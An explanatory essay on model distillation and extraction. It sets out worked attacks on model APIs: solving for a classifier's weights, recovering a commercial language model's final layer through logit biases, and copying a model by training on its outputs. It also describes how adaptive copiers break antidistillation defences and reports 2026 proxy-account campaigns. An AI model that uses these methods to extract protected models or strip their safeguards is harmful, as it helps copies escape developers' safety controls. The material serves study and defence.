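# Should the learned abilities of AI models be made resistant to distillation and transfer?

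## What would it mean for an ability to resist copying?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that receives prompts and returns answers. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download.

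Even when a model's weights are private, an outsider can copy some of its abilities by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. The first model is called the teacher, and the second is called the student.

Companies often distil their own models but object when rivals do it to them, partly for obvious commercial reasons. They also object on safety grounds, because the student model may acquire the teacher's abilities without the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. The question is whether developers should make their models' abilities hard to copy as a safety measure, given the burden this would place on everyone else who uses, studies or checks those models. "Copying" covers several quite different practices, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

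### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to save money. A very large network, or an average of several networks, gave the best results but cost too much to serve to many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the large one's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. These are informative because some wrong answers are much closer to correct than others.

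Take the sentence "She stirred sugar into her …" and suppose that only three words can follow: coffee, tea and shoe. The teacher first gives each word a raw score $v_i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the unlikely words count for more in training.

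| | coffee | tea | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the targets:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q^{(1)}_{y}\big)$$

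The first bracket compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and is smallest when they match. The second is the ordinary training loss, where $q^{(1)}_{y}$ is the probability that the student gives to the correct word $y$ at temperature 1. Hinton and his co-authors got their best results with a small weight $\lambda$ on the correct answers. The factor $T^2$ compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the training signal from the first bracket by roughly that amount.

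Suppose the student's scores are 2, 0 and 0, so it favours coffee but treats tea and shoe alike. At temperature 2 its probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the first bracket is 0.846, compared with a minimum of 0.714 for a perfect match. A training step on that bracket moves each score in proportion to $p_i - q_i$, which is +0.129 for coffee, +0.048 for tea and −0.177 for shoe. If the student had seen only the correct word, coffee, the step would have lowered the scores for tea and shoe by the same amount. With the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from a single example that tea belongs in the sentence and shoe does not.

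On a standard test of handwritten digits, the big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the big one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The smaller network at first rated 3s as too unlikely. After the researchers corrected a single number, its built-in bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test without having seen one in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the big network gave for images of other digits.

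That result suggests that withholding examples of an ability may not protect it from being copied. However, it comes from a tiny task with ten possible answers and full access to the probabilities, and someone copying a modern language model usually has neither.

### Learning from the teacher's text

Many APIs used to return word probabilities along with the text. Providers have since restricted them because of the extraction risk, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out. Distillation of language models therefore typically means fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The copier assembles prompts, saves the teacher's answer to each, and trains the student to produce the same answers. The loss is the ordinary one, added up over the answer word by word, with the teacher's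 word standing in for the correct one:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the teacher's word at position $t$. In the sugar example, the copier now receives the word "coffee" and no numbers, but that word is drawn from the teacher's probabilities. If the provider samples at temperature 1, a copier who asks a thousand times will get "tea" about 119 times. Text carries the same signal with more noise, so a copier without the probabilities can still recover it but needs more samples.

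Long answers partly make up for the noise, especially when they include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Traces give a student model examples of how to break a problem into parts, as well as the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, describes traces as a prime target for copiers, and companies generally hide them entirely or show only a summary.

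A copier can also use the teacher without imitating its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes developers who have a stronger model clean their training data, or grade their own model's attempts at hard problems so that the grades can serve as rewards. A grade may be one word long, which leaves very little text for a defence to alter.

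### Ordinary uses of distillation

Most distillation is routine engineering. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper, an example Helen Toner (2026) gave in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The 2015 paper reported a similar case, in which one distilled network replaced an ensemble of ten speech-recognition networks and kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy on short slices of sound. According to CNAS, Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open-weight model Olmo 3. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which Toner describes as largely accepted so long as they are not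 building a competitor.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In the same advisory, the agencies recognised distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

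Permission separates the accepted cases from the disputed ones, and people draw that line in different places. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. CNAS reserves the term for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms to train a rival model would fall under OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's. Neither definition helps a provider much in judging a particular request, because every copying method in the Frontier Model Forum's brief also has benign uses. For example, a prompt asking a model to explain its working could come from someone trying to copy the model or from a student doing homework.

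### Four routes for an ability to spread

One way to copy a model's ability is to train another model on its outputs. Another is to query the model to work out its weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call both practices model extraction, or model stealing. They judge it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of parameters, although parts can leak.

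Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to add a skill or restore one that the developer tried to remove.

The remaining route is to steal the weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's file is several terabytes, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. The thief would get the entire model and could modify it freely, without the research team, months of work, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. By contrast, Toner says distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training.

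Output defences do nothing against theft of a model's weights. Altered answers, hidden reasoning traces and account bans all act on what passes through the API, which someone who holds the weights doesn't need. A thief can run the model privately, read its full reasoning traces and distil from unaltered answers in any quantity. Developers have spent heavily on cybersecurity and insider screening to protect their weights, but CNAS observes that distillation bypasses these measures because the copier never accesses the weights.

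A rival can also develop the same ability independently, which resistance to copying cannot prevent. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers have kept close behind American ones, and says that public information is not enough to determine how much it contributes.

### Resistance as a measurable gap

It would be a mistake to think of resistance as a lock that is either open or shut. For a defence that alters answers, researchers train one student on ordinary outputs and an identical one on defended outputs, and compare them. Write $s_u$ for the accuracy of the student with undefended outputs and $s_d$ for that of the student with defended ones. Write $t_u$ and $t_d$ for the accuracy of the teacher itself without and with the defence. Then

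$$\text{resistance} = s_u - s_d, \qquad \text{cost to users} = t_u - t_d.$$

A defence has to be judged by its effect on both the student and the teacher, because a teacher that returned gibberish would be perfectly resistant but worthless. Antidistillation sampling, one of the better-known defences, shifts the teacher's choice of words towards ones that should be worse for training a student. Libon and colleagues report that, on a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%, a drop that a paying customer would notice.

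The comparison should also include the student's accuracy before any distillation, $s_0$. If $s_d$ is still well above $s_0$, copying remains worthwhile even though the defence has reduced its benefit.

Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the harm to legitimate users. Toner warns that many ways to restrict copying would probably flag legitimate activity by mistake, and a researcher whose account has been closed gets no answers at all.

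The gap always depends on the copier as well as the defence. Libon and her co-authors argue that any claim of resistance should specify how many queries the copier can make, how many distinct prompts they have, and what the API allows, such as whether a user can dictate the first words of an answer. In their tests of antidistillation sampling at its milder settings, the 40% penalty shrank to a few percent against a copier who could make more queries and tidied up the answers. Most published evaluations had assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. An adaptive attacker, who changes tactics in response to the defence, is more realistic and harder to defend against.

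The gap that matters for safety is also the one that remains after the copier has finished training. Evaluators usually test the student straight after distillation, but a real developer would go on training it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and found that some defences that had looked effective stopped working.

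Defences that block or limit access have to be measured differently, because they change how much data a copier collects rather than what each answer teaches. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from its Claude models by around 90 to 99%. How much this reduces the student's ability depends on how many answers the student needs, and for some skills a tenth of the original data might be plenty.

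### Preventing, detecting, attributing

A developer might want to make the student worse, or it might settle for detecting the copying, either from suspicious patterns in API traffic while the copying is under way or from traces left in the finished student. It might also want to attribute the copying to a particular company, so that a government or a court can act. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) pursue two of these aims by rewriting the teacher's reasoning traces, both to make a student learn less from them and to plant a watermark, a statistical pattern that a later test can look for in the student.

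Developers can also identify who is responsible through ordinary investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) explains how the company traced three campaigns to specific laboratories, partly by correlating IP addresses. Large developers now combine the approaches. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), for example, describes layers of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

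The aim largely determines who bears the burden. Altering answers to prevent copying affects every user, because the provider cannot tell in advance which users will try to copy the model. Detecting copying requires monitoring customers. A watermark can in principle leave the answers as useful as before, but it provides evidence only after the student model has acquired the ability.

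## How much of a model can be taken through its answers?

Since at least 2016, researchers have measured how much a copier can take from an undefended model. They began by recovering the exact weights of very small models, and later mostly trained student models on the answers of larger ones. Nobody could run the earliest attacks against a current language model, but they help explain why APIs return so few numbers today.

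### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online services where customers could train and query a small model. Some services let the model's owner charge others for each prediction. A common type of model was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and converts the total into a probability.

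Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns the probability $p$ that a borrower will repay:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

A copier who doesn't know $w_1$, $w_2$ or $b$ can still undo the last step of the calculation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Each query now yields one linear equation, so three well-chosen queries fix the three unknowns.

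| Income | Debt | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The copier has the lender's whole model and never has to pay for another prediction. Copying a model of this kind with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also trained a handwriting model in their own account on Amazon's live service, then copied it in 70 seconds with 650 queries.

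The equations for a small neural network are not linear, so they can't be solved as neatly, but a computer can still search for weights that fit the answers. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

These attacks rely on precise probabilities. When Tramèr and colleagues assumed a service that returned only the label ("will repay" or "won't"), they could still build a copy that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

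### Copying the skill or copying the mistakes

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, or how often it gives the right answer, from its fidelity, or how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Someone who wants the original's skills needs only accuracy, but fidelity matters more to someone who plans to attack the original, because they can search a faithful copy in private for inputs that cause errors and then use those inputs on the original.

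A copier could get close to a model's accuracy with fairly few answers. In one test, the copier wanted to recognise house numbers in photographs and already had about 73,000 unlabelled pictures. The copier asked the original model to label 250 of them, used the rest to learn what such pictures look like, and reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with the original's 97.4%. A copier who ignored the unlabelled pictures was less accurate than the first, even with 4,000 answers.

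High fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original model's answers, was harder to achieve. On a set of clothing images, student models agreed with the original about 93.4% of the time. The researchers then gave the students further advantages, including the original's starting weights and the order in which it had seen its training examples. Agreement rose only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors introduced small random differences during training.

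Jagielski and colleagues recovered a network's weights directly from its answers. Their method works on networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) whose output follows straight lines joined at kinks. Each kink marks where one hidden unit switches on. Comparing the slopes on either side reveals that unit's weights, up to a scaling that doesn't affect the output. With roughly 1.2 million queries, they copied a network of 100,000 weights so closely that the copy and the original gave different answers for only 2 of 10,000 test images.

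The method required outputs with 64-bit precision, and it fails on deeper networks, where kinks from different layers mix and small errors accumulate. If the same limits hold for language models, a distilled student is more like a new model with some of the teacher's skills than a copy of the teacher. Safety tests of the teacher would then be weak evidence of the student's safety.

### Training a copy on nonsense

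By 2019 many companies were selling models built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly, and fine-tuned for particular jobs, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested how well someone could copy such a model by training the same public BERT on the API's answers, without any of the provider's training data. Some queries were random strings of words, and others used text from Wikipedia.

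| Task | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (score out of 100) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |

For the last task, even the Wikipedia version paired a real paragraph with a jumbled question. Hiding the probabilities and returning only labels hardly helped the provider. The copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on film reviews and from 77.8% to 77.1% on the sentence task. Unlike copying a model by solving equations, training a student on its answers can work without the exact probabilities.

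The copies did well largely because they started from pretrained models. When Krishna and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the same Wikipedia queries, it scored at most 58.9 on the passage task, compared with 86.1 for the copy that started from BERT. The network was capable of more, since it reached 79.5 when trained on real questions. A copy that started from XLNet, a stronger public model, scored 89.2 using the same answers from BERT. The base model supplied most of the copy's knowledge of language, and the API's answers mainly trained it to apply that knowledge to the task.

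### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover precise information about the weights of a large commercial language model, specifically those of its final layer.

Just before a language model scores the possible next words, it has condensed the prompt into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state. The final layer is a matrix $W$ that turns this list into one raw score for every word in the vocabulary:

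$$z = W\,g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$, and $z$ is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so the scores can't all vary independently. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, 4,096 hidden numbers produce 32,000 scores.

The sugar sentence shows why. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the scores for coffee, tea and shoe are $a$, $b$ and $2a-3b$. A hidden state of (6, 4) gives the earlier scores of 6, 4 and 0. Another prompt, with a hidden state of (1, 2), gives 1, 2 and −4. A third, with (7, 6), gives 7, 6 and −4, which is the sum of the first two lists. Every list of three scores lies on the same plane, so a copier who sees only the scores can work out that the hidden state has two numbers.

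With thousands of words and some rounding error, the copier needs a more systematic way to count. They collect the scores for more than $h$ prompts in a matrix $Q$ and apply a singular value decomposition:

$$Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are independent directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how much the scores vary along each. About $h$ of these values are large, and the rest are close to zero because they reflect only rounding. Counting the large values gives the size of the hidden state. For five of six open-weight models, the count was within one of the true size. For the smallest version of GPT-2, the method found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757.

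The decomposition also reveals the layer up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$, because $U\Sigma = WG$. In the sugar example, the copier learns which plane the scores lie on but not which directions within it correspond to the model's $a$ and $b$.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest words, but it also let users add a bias to the score of chosen words, a feature with ordinary uses such as keeping answers to a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to a word $i$, which pushed it into the top five beside the word $R$ that was already there. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the term they share:

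$$z_R - z_i = \log p_R - \log p_i + B$$

Each query revealed the scores of four more words in this way. Repeating the process across the vocabulary recovered every word's score for one prompt, up to a constant, and the copier could then do the same for other prompts.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models, and the company confirmed that every size they found was correct.

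| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The price was low for something companies treated as secret, but the final layer is only a small part of the model. In a model with LLaMA 7B's dimensions, it holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it.

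After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in ways like those the researchers had proposed. One change was to stop users from combining word biases with log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the bias option would block the attack, but some people use that option to control a model's output. Removing only the log-probabilities would not block it, because a copier can adjust the biases until the model's top word changes and infer the scores from that. The restrictions also deprived outside researchers of useful measurements.

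Completely blocking this attack would not stop someone from training a student on the model's text, and that route matters more for the safety question.

### What the imitators of ChatGPT learned

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by training their own imitators, with up to 13 billion weights. They gathered most of their data from public websites where people had posted conversations with ChatGPT. Monitoring API traffic would not have caught this, because the researchers did not send those queries themselves.

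Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the answers from models trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But imitation training, even with more data, didn't improve the models' scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them.

The imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained imitator also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it used a list again in 83% of cases. In one example, an imitator explained a machine-learning method with the same overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT, but got the content completely wrong. The crowdworkers had mostly missed such errors.

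Gudibande and colleagues got better results from a narrower experiment. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short trivia questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and trained student models on those alone.

| Training data | Student with 7 billion weights | Student with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
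| ChatGPT's trivia answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed more than half of the gap. The 6,000 examples probably didn't contain the facts the test asked about. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a model learns most of what it knows in its original training, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They concluded that open-source developers would gain more from building a better base model than from collecting more imitation data.

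As training went on, the imitation models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text when given prompts that tend to elicit it. This complicates the worry that a student model will have its teacher's skills without its safeguards, because refusals can carry over unless whoever trains the student removes them from the training data.

### Why the reasoning students did better

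Later evidence has weakened the 2023 result, which suggested that companies with strong models had little to fear from distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, together with several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on curated reasoning data. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on training with such data, cites them as evidence that reasoning can pass to smaller models. One of the distilled models, with 7 billion weights, was good enough at mathematics to serve as the teacher in later research on distillation.

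Other groups found that the transfer was easy. Snorkel AI's *Research spotlight* (2025) describes work by Li and colleagues in which smaller models learned to reason by training on traces from R1 and a similar model, QwQ. The overall structure of a trace mattered more than the details of each step. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, by Hu, Lu and colleagues, reports notable improvements in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

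Researchers explained this success in the same terms as the earlier failure. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested whether distilled models learn the teacher's reasoning or only its style, using synthetic traces that reproduced the stylistic patterns of real ones. Students trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as those trained on real ones, even when some of the synthetic traces led to wrong answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) describe the finding more strongly in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, where they say students learned better from the uniform synthetic traces than from the original data from a stronger model.

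Other experiments suggest that models can learn from incorrect traces. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), students sometimes learned more from model-written traces that ended in a wrong answer than from correct solutions written by people. The proposed explanation is that text from another model is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write. Human solutions also became more useful when a model paraphrased them. But *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found mixed results across three question-answering tests. Incorrect traces led to the best final answers on one, correct traces on another, and training without traces on the third.

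Much of the apparent conflict with the 2023 findings comes from using "style" to mean different things. For models that imitated ChatGPT, it meant lists and a confident tone, which don't affect whether an answer is right. In a reasoning trace, style includes splitting a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake. Because a model can build on what it has already written, these habits give it more chances to get the answer right. A student model that copies them may solve problems it previously got wrong, even if it has learned no new mathematics.

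This only works if the student already has the knowledge to reason with, so the base model matters a great deal. The students of 2023 started from GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models, while copiers in 2025 could start from much stronger open-weight models. Krishna and colleagues had seen the same dependence with BERT. If this account is right, distilling reasoning partly draws out abilities that the base model's developer had already built in, and a defence applied to the teacher can't remove those.

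The training data also matched the test better. Conversations collected from the web cover many subjects thinly, whereas reasoning datasets concentrate on mathematics and code, which are also the subjects researchers test the students on. The trivia experiment had already shown how much this match matters, so a student with excellent mathematics scores may have gained little elsewhere. The gains are probably smallest on obscure facts, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the student never learned.

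It is hard to say how much each of these explains, because the R1 students had better base models, more focused data and full reasoning traces all at once. None of these experiments changed one of the three while holding the others at their 2023 level.

Students also do not copy everything about how their teachers reason. Reasoning models often write "wait" before reconsidering a step, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) attributed most of this habit to training on other models' reasoning traces. A small mathematics model learned the habit from only 512 examples, then lost it during further reinforcement learning. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that the teachers put more effort into problems that people find hard. Their distilled students wrote at similar length but did not match effort to difficulty in the same way.

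### Learning from summaries

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about defences that alter a teacher's answers, but it also tests what a student can learn when a company shows only summaries of its traces. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, and the tests were GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
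|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on the school problems looks enormous, but the starting score of 0.76% is so low that it probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than an inability to do the arithmetic. Training on bare answers teaches the student to state a number straight away, while even a short summary shows it how to work through the problem first. Almost any competent worked solutions might have had much of this effect. To find out what the commercial teachers contributed, Allouah and colleagues would have needed to train another student on solutions from an ordinary open-weight model.

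On the competition problems, summaries added only about one to five percentage points over bare answers.

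## Who is copying frontier models, and how have governments responded?

Academic experiments on distillation mostly use small student models and modest sets of answers. American developers accuse Chinese companies of collecting far more, with millions of answers taken from the strongest commercial models. Nearly all of the public evidence comes from those developers and from the US government. They can see records that outsiders can't, but they also have reasons to make the problem look large.

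### The accusations of February 2026

DeepSeek came under suspicion soon after it released R1. In a 2025 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the exchanges to three Chinese developers, based partly on the metadata attached to each request.

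| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after | Grounds for attribution, besides IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for its own model's answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censors | Metadata pointing to specific researchers |
| Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision, later reasoning traces | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
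| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that open accounts under false names and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

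When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so this is weaker evidence than the metadata. Individual prompts are weak evidence too. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any customer might send. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders cannot verify this pattern.

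Other companies have reported similar attempts. In the same month, OpenAI wrote to the select committee about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026), and Google published its own account of distillation attempts. xAI had reported some in 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. These companies compete with one another, and Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, so the accusations are hard to dismiss as one company's mistake.

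### Larger numbers in September

By September the counts were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages are a fairer comparison.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
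| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The averages are calculated as if Alibaba and Moonshot were active for all three months. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models.

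However, not every exchange yields a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software and research new model designs. This help may well have sped up Alibaba's work, but it is closer to engineering assistance than to copying a model.

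The relayed requests exposed people who did not know that Claude was involved. One DeepSeek customer was handling data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry, and the requests that reached Anthropic contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

The remaining two companies got their data less directly. SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had probably built the service to collect its users' conversations.

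### What the federal agencies added

The strongest official accusation also came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

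Anthropic's report covers all of the six except StepFun. It also covers Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't among the agencies' six. Because the agencies included StepFun, they probably had evidence beyond what Anthropic published, though some of it may have come from other American developers.

They made three recommendations to American companies:

- detect suspicious accounts and prompts, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance
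- subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data
- share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, since each sees only part of a campaign

The second recommendation has an obvious cost, because a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects could receive worse answers without knowing it.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. But apart from some of the GPT-4 models, every model on the list came out after R1, and a few came out after the stated period had ended. The list includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

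The agencies may have been counting DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, which would explain much of the list but not the dates they gave. Either way, the list does little to explain the original R1, whose main advance was its long reasoning. The GPT-4 models available at the time didn't reason that way, and OpenAI's o1, which did, isn't on the list.

The list for Moonshot also has an odd entry, gpt-oss-20b. This is an open-weight model from OpenAI, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to train on its answers. These oddities make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher models contributed to which student models. They don't cast much doubt on the 2026 campaigns, for which Anthropic's figures are far more specific.

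### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies found the answers worth collecting, but not how much worse their models would have been without those answers.

Toner was more cautious in her April testimony. She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thought this clearly helped them. But she judged several other factors at least as important, among them that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative and that companies can acquire secrets in other ways. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its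 AI chips. Shortly before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. Researchers who change employers also take methods with them, and a useful method may take only a sentence to describe.

Toner spoke before the September figures came out. Alibaba's total alone was more than nine times the number of exchanges Anthropic had reported in February, so the boost may be larger than it looked then. Anthropic also reported that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, though it gave no figures.

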